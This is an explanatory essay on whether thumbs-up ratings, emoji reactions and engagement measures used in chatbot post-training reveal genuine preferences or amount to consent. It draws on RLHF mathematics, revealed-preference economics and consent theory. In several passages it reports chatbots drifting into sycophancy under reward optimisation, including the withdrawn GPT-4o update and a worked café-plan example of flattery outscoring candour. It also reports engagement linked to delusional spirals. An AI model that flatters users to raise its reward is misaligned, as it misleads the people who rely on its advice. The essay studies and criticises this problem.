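# Can operational consent and engagement signals reveal genuine human preference in AI training?

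## How do approval and engagement become training signals?

Companies first train an AI chatbot to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, and then adjust it until its answers suit the people who use it. The second stage, called post-training, requires some measure of what people want. Much of that measure comes from people's behavior, such as paid workers picking the better of two answers, users tapping a thumbs-up, or customers coming back the next day. Developers treat these actions as evidence of preference and tune their systems to get more of them. How well such actions reveal preference is partly an old question, since economists and philosophers have long argued about what can be inferred about people from their choices.

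Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a café. The chatbot calls the plan inspired but doesn't mention that her budget leaves out the rent. She gives the response a thumbs-up. What has the developer learned from her rating?

A thumbs-up records that one person marked one answer as good at one moment. She may have found the answer useful, enjoyed its praise, or meant the tap as a thank-you. She never saw a blunter answer beside it, so the log does not show how she would have responded to one. It also does not show what she will think of the praise later, when her rent is due.

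### Consent, signals and preferences

*Operational consent* is consent that an observer infers from measurable conduct, such as clicking "agree", carrying on or not objecting. The phrase is a working label, not an established term. A developer relies on operational consent when it treats the café owner's tap, or her continued use of the product, as permission to teach its chatbot to praise business plans, even though nobody asked her about this. In a deliberate, informed authorisation, by contrast, she would know what she was permitting. Her consent can also differ from her preference, since she might agree to training that she dislikes, or like an answer without agreeing to its effect on later models.

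A user's thumbs-up is an *approval signal*, a deliberate positive or negative mark on an output. The twenty minutes she spends in the chat and her return the next morning are *engagement signals*, records of use that she produces without judging anything. A preference is her ranking of one outcome above another, which no log contains directly. If she reports it in a survey, a rating or a setting, it is a stated preference. If someone infers it from her choices, it is a revealed preference, though the theory behind that inference has its own problems.

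A *genuine* preference must meet three further conditions. It has to last beyond a passing mood. The person has to endorse it when informed, which for the café owner means after someone has mentioned the rent. And the system being judged must not have produced it by illegitimate influence, such as deceiving her or exploiting her loneliness. Ordinary persuasion by good reasons is legitimate, though the line is hard to draw.

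Philosophers dispute whether a genuine preference needs all three. A sudden wish to go swimming may be gone by evening and still seem to be the person's own, which suggests that stability is not required. Some hold that a desire belongs to whoever endorses it on reflection, whatever influences produced it. Others reply that a skilled enough manipulator could produce the endorsement too, so they also require that the desire arose in an acceptable way. Endorsement has the widest support but is hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, cites two economists on this difficulty. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish he did not want it.

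In chatbot research, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a person's values, the principles that guide her across many situations, and shallow preferences that apply only in particular situations. It notes that most preference datasets capture these short-term preferences. The café owner's tap could reflect a preference that passes every test, but the developer can't tell from the tap alone.

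### From a choice to a reward

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). OpenAI set the usual three-stage method with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a base model on well-written answers to questions, which produces a starting model that can hold a conversation. They then ask people to compare answers and train a second model to predict their choices. Finally, they adjust the starting model so that the second model scores its answers more highly.

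The comparisons come from *raters*, people a company recruits, usually for pay, to compare or score outputs. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and says which is better, often on a graded scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers generally reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The method relies on people finding it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. "Chosen" means only that the rater picked that answer over the other, and both may be wrong. Raters also follow long written instructions that the developer and the data vendor have agreed on, so their comparisons reflect the developer's specification as well as their own taste. Lambert reports that a small contract for this work costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks.

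Developers next turn the choices into scores, with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5. The *reward model* is a language model that outputs such a score for any prompt and answer. Developers adjust it to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the whole collection, which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Once fitted, it can score answers that no rater has seen.

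In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this would carry the model into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that appears in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), each answer earns

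net reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start),

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model under training and the starting model give to that answer. The developer sets β. A larger value holds the model near its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 raters compare the flattering answer to the café plan (A) with a candid one (B), and 73 choose A. The formula then requires a score gap of log(73/27), or almost exactly 1, so the reward model might score A at 2 and B at 1. Scores of 12 and 11 would work equally well, since only the difference matters. Suppose also that these are the only two possible answers and that the starting model gives A 20% of the time. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by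 e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The trained model then gives A about 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

So if the developer optimises hard enough, a 73–27 split among raters can become near-uniform flattery from the same data, with hardly any influence from the 27 who wanted candour. The calculation also gives the same gap of 1 whether 73 raters felt strongly and 27 felt strongly the other way, or all 100 were close to indifferent and leaned a little towards A. Lambert adds in a lecture that the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the framing of the comparison, while raters change their minds during and after the labelling.

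Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective, but it trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers instead of fitting a separate reward model first.

### What a signal costs, and what silence means

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta objected that rater comparisons are expensive and that the raters are not the customers. They instead built a reward model from ordinary users' behaviour. Their signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart that a user of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, then assembled a million examples in which they raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough positive examples to learn from.

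Most of the zeros in such a dataset stand for people who did nothing, and some of them may have loved the answer but not known about the gesture. Han and colleagues found that, with these labels, their reward model sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The people who do react are also an unrepresentative sample. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the chatbot, and users often give them to close a conversation warmly.

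Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial characters, had earlier interpreted silence the opposite way. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried labeling an answer a failure if the user pressed the button for a new one, and satisfactory otherwise. They also tried using conversation length, labeling the last few answers before the user left as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging. In the simplest version, an answer was a success if the user replied to it. That may be a fair guess in an entertainment app, but when an assistant helps people with tax forms, the final answer before a user leaves is quite likely the one that solved the problem.

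| Signal | Who gives it | What it costs them | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater comparison | A recruited rater, usually paid | Time spent reading two answers, which the developer pays for | Little room for it: the task demands a choice, or a tie where the scale allows one |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A user who chooses to vote | One tap | Unclear: content, indifferent or already gone |
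| Emoji reaction | A user who knows the gesture and bothers with it | A press and a tap | Han and colleagues label it 0, the same as disapproval |
| Regenerating an answer | A dissatisfied or merely curious user | One tap and a short wait | Irvine and colleagues count it as satisfaction |
| Copying an answer | A user with some use for the text | Almost nothing, since copying serves her own purpose | Little: reading may have been enough |
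| Conversation length | Every user, by carrying on | Time and attention | Boredom, a solved problem or an interruption |
| Return the next day | Every user, by coming back | Time, and perhaps the start of a habit | Dissatisfaction, or no further need |

Conversation length is a convenient measure because every user provides it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later work on social chatbots, which included a model that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of an answer, on the reasoning that continuing indicates satisfying content. But people also keep talking for other reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and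 lonely or infatuated users may just talk more, but it still makes length hard to accept as a direct measure of how well the answers served users.

Approval and engagement also overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it predicted whether users stayed. When the share of a user's first-day messages with hearts rose by ten percentage points, the odds that she was still active in her second week rose by 8%, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers acknowledged that the heart is a proxy and said they did not claim to optimise true satisfaction. But because they judged proxies partly by retention, an engagement measure helped decide which kind of approval would count.

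Some signals come from behavior that users don't intend as a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in what users type next, such as a request for clarification. Training on the content of that feedback helped with short, researcher-designed questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) fits reward models to mouse movement and gaze. These features mattered more to the models' predictions than answer length, which is usually among a reward model's strongest cues. Gaze may well predict which answer a reader will pick, but it is about the weakest evidence of consent that conduct can provide, because she has done nothing on purpose.

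### Reward, launch test and public ranking

Developers can use the same signal in different ways. The most direct is as a reward in training, where the signal changes what the model does. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Irvine and colleagues left their chatbot's parameters unchanged and had the reward model pick which of several drafted replies the user saw. Nie and colleagues judged the data from users too noisy to serve as the main reward, even after heavy filtering. They relied chiefly on trained raters, and used predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help choose which sample answers the next model would learn from. However, the raters ranked answers by how engaging they were, so a careful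 human comparison can also target engagement if the instructions ask for it.

A signal can also serve as a *launch test*. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or new model and compares their behaviour. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week and measured "breadth" (how regularly users engaged at all) and "depth" (how much those who engaged did so). OpenAI's small-scale tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a raw log, because the difference between the groups comes from the model and not from which users were in each group.

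A launch test can catch a faulty reward if it measures something other than that reward. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version of the company's social chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, whereas successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Their test could detect a chatbot that users found less engaging, but not one that they found engaging and would later regret using.

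The protection weakens when the reward and the test share a source. Han and colleagues proposed using their model, which predicts heart reactions, as both. Across ten earlier model versions, none of which they had trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. They recommended it as a release test alongside separate checks for safety, factuality and helpfulness. The result supports using the test on models that weren't trained directly for hearts. A model trained to raise the score is harder to test this way, because any mistake in the score will have shaped the model and will also help it pass.

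The last use is a *public ranking*. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie, and the site ranks the models by these votes. The votes don't change any model directly, but developers care about their models' rank. Arena also sells A/B testing to companies, and according to Lambert's lecture, its annualised revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to do so. For the café owner's question, such a ranking would record which answer strangers liked on first reading.

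### What else shapes a model now

Human preference is one of several training signals. The web edition of Lambert's RLHF Book divides current post-training into supervised training on example answers, preference tuning by RLHF and its relatives, and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as a program confirming that a mathematical answer is correct or that code passes its tests, so they don't depend on anyone's approval. Developers can also use these checks to build preference pairs, each made up of a correct solution and an incorrect one.

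Other rewards begin with a written text. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model uses a list of principles to critique answers and produce comparisons. Rubrics break a task into criteria that a model can grade one at a time. Both methods use AI feedback, which has spread largely because of its low cost. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that it made experiments cheaper and faster once models of about GPT-4's ability could judge reliably, which earlier models could not. However, Manning, which publishes the textbook's print edition, says in its summary of the chapter on AI feedback that people remain essential for setting objectives and creating benchmarks.

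OpenAI said in 2025 that its rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and also on whether users like them. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central part in post-training, although developers now often add data generated from written specifications or constitutions. Outsiders cannot tell how large a part human feedback plays because, as Lambert notes, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

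The newer methods replace human approval more for some questions than for others. A program can check a sum, and graders can use a rubric to check whether advice about opening a café mentions rent. But there is no answer key for whether to encourage a nervous woman who wants to open one, or how warmly, so developers fall back on what people seem to prefer for questions like these.

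## When does a choice reveal a preference?

A developer who infers what users want from their clicks is relying on an idea that economists have used since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based on purchases instead of *utility*, the unobservable satisfaction that earlier economists supposed people got from goods. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. Online platforms make a similar assumption when they infer what users want from their behaviour, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*.

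### What consistency shows

Choices reveal a preference only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that someone who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available. Suppose a customer picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and a sandwich, and the next day the sandwich has sold out. Picking soup again would satisfy the axiom, but switching to salad would violate it, because soup and salad were available on both days.

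Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that the order of the questions matters with a customer like this. If the waiter offers all three dishes at once, she takes soup. If he first asks whether she wants the sandwich and only then offers the other two, she ends up with salad. No single ranking of the dishes produces both results. But if her choices from every possible menu satisfy the axiom, she behaves exactly as if she had a ranking and always took the highest-ranked dish available.

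A list of choices isn't enough even to identify a violation of the axiom. In Amartya Sen's example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. He is being polite, but his choices appear to break the axiom because he chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

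A consistent chooser can also choose badly. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man whose happiness an observer can measure perfectly, and who always takes the option that makes him least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices satisfy the axiom, so a ranking describes them, but that ranking is the reverse of his real one. In a milder example, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would conclude that he prefers candidate A, but he chose A only because that file was on top.

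Sen had made a broader complaint in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He wrote that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Someone who has no use for these distinctions may never contradict himself, but he "must be a bit of a fool".

### The case for trusting behaviour

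There are still good reasons to give behaviour a lot of weight. A user who tells a survey that she wants blunt criticism gives up nothing by saying so, and may say it because it sounds mature. If she then spends her own time and money on a gentler chatbot, that is at least some evidence against her answer. She also knows her own circumstances better than any observer does. The woman with the café plan may have worked out the rent months ago and wanted encouragement that evening, in which case a critic would be wrong to call her thumbs-up a mistake.

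Overruling her is also paternalistic, because a company or regulator that decides which of her choices were errors may put its own values in place of hers. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, describes the traditional liberal view that people's choices reasonably indicate how much they value what they choose. Sen questions this view because people with few options, such as women in households that men dominate, may form *adaptive preferences*, lowering their expectations and accepting their lot. That surely happens, but an outsider could use the same argument to dismiss almost any choice he dislikes, so he needs evidence in each case that the options were narrow.

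Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, thinks that measuring people's well-being directly and inferring it from their choices both run into serious conceptual difficulties. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) instead define welfare by choice itself. In their view, a choice can guide us simply because the person made it, whether or not it expresses a deeper wish.

### Beliefs matter too

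The best-known philosophical objection is that a choice depends on what a person believes as well as what she wants. A man who orders mushroom soup may love mushrooms or may have misread the menu. The café owner approves an answer she believes is complete. If she had known it was incomplete, she might have rejected it, even with the same preferences. So an observer can infer her preference from her choice only if he already knows what she believed.

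Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, separated choice from preference. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He shared their wish for testable theories but disagreed that this required avoiding all reference to mental states.

Some economists reply that they never meant to describe a mind. According to Lehtinen's *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011), the game theorist Ken Binmore holds that one option has a higher utility than another *because* the person would choose it. On this definition, explaining her choice by the option's utility is a fallacy. Lehtinen objects that players in a game never get to choose among all its outcomes, so their moves cannot define how much they value each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,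 for example, two players each choose whether to cooperate, but neither can choose "we both cooperate", because that also depends on the other. Similarly, a chatbot user can choose between two answers, but she never chooses between a world in which everybody's chatbot flatters and one in which none does.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend what they call "mindless economics" by arguing that economics and psychology address different questions, so findings in one cannot refute the other. The blog post *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* argues that the general principle is sensible but that they take it too far. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which scientists also cannot observe directly.

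How far these replies succeed depends on the economist's purpose. A company that only wants to predict which answer users will tap doesn't need to know why they tap it. But when it trains a model to give more of those answers because users want them, it makes a claim about what is good for users. Rubinstein and Salant similarly say that economists have people's mental preferences in mind when they discuss welfare.

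### Which choices should count?

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to rank options by a person's choices even when those choices conflict. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation, such as the order of the options or the time of day, that may affect a choice but should not matter when someone evaluates it. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, they leave the two unranked.

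Suppose the café owner picks the flattering answer over the candid one at night and does the reverse in the morning, but at any hour picks either one over an answer in a language she can't read. Bernheim and Rangel would rank both above the unreadable answer, but neither above the other. They prove that their ranking is never circular, so someone who follows it cannot keep moving to a better option and end up back where she started.

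Their rule can leave many comparisons open. To settle more of them, Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that a person made while mistaken about her options, perhaps because she overlooked or forgot something, misjudged the consequences or was slow to learn from experience. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be run over. Similarly, if a simple test showed that the café owner had overlooked the rent, this approach would exclude her thumbs-up and instead count the choices she made after someone pointed out the rent.

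The conflict between night and morning is harder to resolve because she may know all the facts both times. One could say that she judges more calmly in the morning, or that only someone anxious at night can appreciate encouragement. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict over time and conclude that choice patterns alone cannot resolve it. Asking her to choose between the two doesn't help much, because she has to make that choice at a particular time too, and we would still need a reason to favor that time.

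*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises a more ambitious approach in behavioural economics that strips away people's errors and treats whatever is left as what they really want. This approach assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent whose preferences are stable and don't depend on context. There may be no such agent, and people may form some preferences only while answering a question. The criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel because they don't claim to uncover hidden preferences, but for the same reason they have to leave more questions open.

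### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer cannot learn which of a person's choices were errors from data alone, however much there is. They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. Her *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it, which is a bit like recovering two numbers from their product.

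Suppose the café owner sees a flattering answer and a candid one and picks the flattering one. At least three pairs of goal and decision process explain her choice:

| What she wants | How she decides | What she picks | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: flattering answer 1, candid answer 0 | Takes the option with the highest number | Flattering answer | More flattery |
| The opposite: flattering answer −1, candid answer 0 | Takes the option with the lowest number | Flattering answer | More candour |
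| Neither: both answers 0 | Takes the flattering answer whatever the numbers | Flattering answer | Either, since she is indifferent |

Watching her for longer would not separate them. Even if the developer knew what she would do in every possible situation, he could give a 1 to whatever she does and a 0 to everything else, and call her perfectly rational. He could also reverse the signs and call her perfectly perverse, or set every number to 0 and treat her behaviour as reflex. This ambiguity is worse than the one in reward-model scores, where 12 and 11 work as well as 2 and 1 but the answers stay in the same order. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, it will fall short of the best result under some possible reward function by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

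Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the second row, absurd as it looks, because all three pairs above are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by defining the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three pairs are only slightly longer than that description, since they add just a short instruction, such as "give a 1 to whatever she does".

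The instruction to reverse both the goal and the decision process is also short, so for any sensible account of what she wants, there is another of about the same complexity in which she wants the opposite.

A sensible account might be that she wants her café to survive but praise sways her, more when she is tired and less when the subject is money. To predict her behaviour, the account has to specify how strong each of these effects is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such accounts are more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, supported by examples. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses a favourite explanation in a single symbol. Still, their result about reversed goals doesn't need the conjecture, and a rule that cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite is not much use for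 training.

### The assumptions that break the tie

To choose between the explanations, an observer has to assume something about how people make decisions or about what they are likely to want. RLHF already contains such an assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula treats raters as *noisily rational*: they usually choose the answer they value more, and their errors are random. That is how the earlier 73–27 split put the flattering answer about 1 ahead of the candid one. But suppose praise also attracts raters without making the answer any more valuable to them. If b is the strength of this pull, the formula becomes

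P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b).

The same 73% now implies that r_A − r_B + b is about 1. The flattering answer is better by 1 if b is 0, but worse by 0.5 if b is 1.5. Another million comparisons of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate r_A − r_B from b.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin show in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that we can sometimes infer a person's preference from his choices if we assume he makes a particular kind of error. Suppose a coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a man chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy, he thinks the other side is due, so he is choosing blueberries for the outcome he thinks more likely and must prefer them. But if he simply enjoys betting on a change,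 we can't tell from his choices which berries he prefers.

When two explanations fit the same choices, deciding between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative* assumptions. Counting the pull of praise as an error, and so putting it in b, means judging that enjoying praise is not a good reason to value an answer. Someone who thinks the enjoyment is a real benefit would put it in r instead. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

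People make such judgements about each other every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions, though they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

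Looking at how someone reached a decision can also help show what they wanted. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. Evidence that she was calculating the odds from the cards would favour the first explanation, and evidence that she was relying on Bob's manner would favour the second. But an observer would first have to know what the different parts of her thinking represented, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

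It may still be possible to infer preferences from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. In practice, a developer has to decide whether he can reasonably assume that people mostly choose what they want in the kind of choice he records.

### When a choice is good evidence

That assumption is most reasonable when the chooser is unlikely to be mistaken, and Bernheim and Rangel's list of ways people misjudge their options suggests what to look for. The chooser should know what her options are. With a chatbot's advice, she also needs to know what the answer leaves out, which is often hardest to notice. She needs a real alternative too, which a user who sees only one answer doesn't have. Someone with no other source of help may accept an answer she doesn't much like.

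Feedback on the outcome matters because it can correct a false belief. Someone who buys lunch at a new place knows within the hour whether she enjoyed it. If she takes advice about savings, it may be years before she learns whether the advice was good, and even then she may not know whether the advice or the market was responsible for the result. Repeated choices also help, because passing moods and random mistakes tend to average out.

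Repetition is not enough to reveal a preference without the other conditions, because a systematic error can also repeat. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages a brain system that forecasts rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user meets cues associated with the drug. A hundred choices made near those cues may all contain the same error. Bernheim and Rangel would give more weight to choices the person makes in other circumstances, such as a commitment in advance.

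These conditions rest on reasoning about how errors arise, so how much each one matters in practice is an open question. They still help distinguish signals that look alike in a log. A programmer who asks two chatbots for code every day, runs it and keeps going back to the one whose code works comes close to meeting all four. The café owner meets none of them if she has overlooked the rent when she taps the thumbs-up. She has seen only one answer, won't know how the plan turned out for months, and will probably open only one café.

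## Does continued use or a click of approval amount to consent?

A choice can be good evidence of what someone wants without giving anyone permission to act on it. If a man who plans to paint his fence green comes home from holiday to find that his neighbour has already done it, he has the outcome he wanted, but he never authorised it. People can also consent to things they don't want, as when a mother signs the form for a school trip that she considers a waste of money and would rather didn't happen.

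Operational consent merges these two questions. If a developer concludes from the café owner's thumbs-up that she wants encouraging answers, it makes a claim about her mind, which further evidence could support or undermine. If it also treats the tap as permission to train its next model on her conversation, it claims that she gave consent, which evidence about her tastes cannot establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a hypothetical case in which patients refuse a treatment although a highly reliable algorithm predicts that people like them will be glad to have had it. Law and common opinion still favour respecting the refusal.

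### What valid consent requires

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. To consent is to agree to let someone do a particular thing to you, understood in a particular way. A patient who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has not agreed to the same touching for another purpose. The agreement counts only if several conditions hold, and the café owner's thumbs-up meets some of them better than others.

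| Condition | What it requires | The café owner's thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She receives the information that matters to the decision | Perhaps somewhere in the terms of service, but not beside the button |
| Understanding | She grasps that information | She may think she is only rating an answer |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or manipulates her into agreeing | Probably met, since she could ignore the button |
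| Capacity | She is able to make this kind of decision | Probably met, though other users may be children or in a crisis |
| A specific object | She agrees to a particular use | She approves an answer, and the button doesn't mention training |
| Power to withdraw | She can change her mind | She can undo the tap, but not its effect on a model already trained |

Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, limit disclosure to what a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. By the same standard, the café owner doesn't need to know how a reward model works, but she probably does need to know that her tap may make later models more flattering, that the company may keep her conversation, and that she can't undo its influence after training.

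Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued in their 1986 book, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, that people use the phrase "informed consent" for two different things. One is *autonomous authorisation*, in which a person intentionally permits a proposal that they substantially understand, without being substantially controlled by others. The other is approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation without giving legally effective consent, because she is under age. An adult who signs a hospital form without reading it may give legally effective consent without autonomously authorising the treatment.

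Institutions can easily lose sight of the first sense. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians said that informed consent involved a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient. Rooney and Foley (2018), in *An Online Consent Maturity Model*, find a similar gap online. Someone who clicks "I Agree" under a long legal text may not be meaningfully informed, yet the click can protect the company from legal sanction.

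So the café owner may have given institutional consent when she signed up, if the terms mentioned training and the law accepts such terms. Her thumbs-up adds little to that. It is an autonomous authorisation of training only if she knew it would permit training and meant it to.

### Can staying count as agreeing?

A developer might reply that people often consent without saying so. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines tacit consent as consent given through actions or omissions, including silence, rather than by explicit agreement. Political philosophers have argued about it for more than three centuries, because few citizens have explicitly agreed to obey their government.

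John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by travelling on its roads. *Locke and Hume on consent* (Green, 2012) points out that Locke relied on consent to explain both why subjects must obey the state and who has the right to rule. But if merely being in a country counts as consent, it is hard to see how anyone there could refuse.

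David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left, and argued that staying aboard doesn't mean the man consents to the captain's authority. Hume also thought that a person can consent tacitly only if he believes the matter depends on his choice.

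Chatbot users are rarely in the position of the man on the ship, since most can switch to another app. Some have less freedom because their employer requires a particular product or everyone they need to reach uses the same platform. Hume's remark about belief applies even to users who could leave easily, because a user who is unaware that the company trains on her conversations doesn't think that anything about training depends on whether she stays.

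A. John Simmons asked when silence counts as consent. In his example, which the philosopher T. R. Edward discusses, a chairman announces a plan to his board, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, because they all heard the announcement and could easily have objected. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent Individual Will and Political Obligation* quotes several of Simmons's conditions. It must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this. She must know how to object and have a definite and reasonable period in which to do so. Simmons also required that dissent be reasonably easy and that its consequences not be extremely harmful to her. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he concluded that Locke's argument from tacit consent fails.

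Continued use of a chatbot usually fails the first condition, because sending another message doesn't suggest that the sender is settling a question. If a company told every user what it planned to do with her chats, gave her a month to decide and let her refuse with one tap in the same message, someone who read this and carried on might well have consented tacitly. If the company had instead buried the plan in its revised terms, her silence would be very weak evidence of consent.

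Joseph Raz defined consent more permissively than Simmons, and his example of a park resembles a service whose terms say "by using this service you agree". Visitors are notified that everyone who enters must follow certain rules, but they typically enter to enjoy themselves, not to take on an obligation. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz required only that a person believe her behaviour will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because she holds this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. So a visitor may consent by walking in, even if she is thinking only about the flowers. The café owner fails even this easier test if she doesn't believe that her tap permits anything.

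### Control without authorisation

A developer that deploys a model, chooses the default settings and decides which signals to train on clearly has control. Farzulla (2026) argues in the working paper *The Axiom of Consent* that this control is never evidence of consent by itself. Farzulla distinguishes *operative control*, the procedure that actually selects the outcome, from *authorisation*, whether the people affected agreed to that procedure.

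The paper warns in particular against inferring consent from a lack of resistance. When few people object, they may approve, but they may also have no way out or find opposition difficult or risky, or the chosen measure may miss the conflict. A developer that sees no drop in use after an update can't tell from the usage figures which explanation is right. Complaints don't prove that authorisation was missing either, since people sometimes resent a decision they agreed to.

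Farzulla turns authorisation into a formula. A decision is authorised if

Σ sᵢcᵢ ≥ θ Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the stake of person i, cᵢ is 1 if that person consented and 0 otherwise, and θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The paper's "axiom" sets θ at 1, so everyone with a stake must consent. Lower thresholds represent majority rules, which Farzulla treats as departures from the principle.

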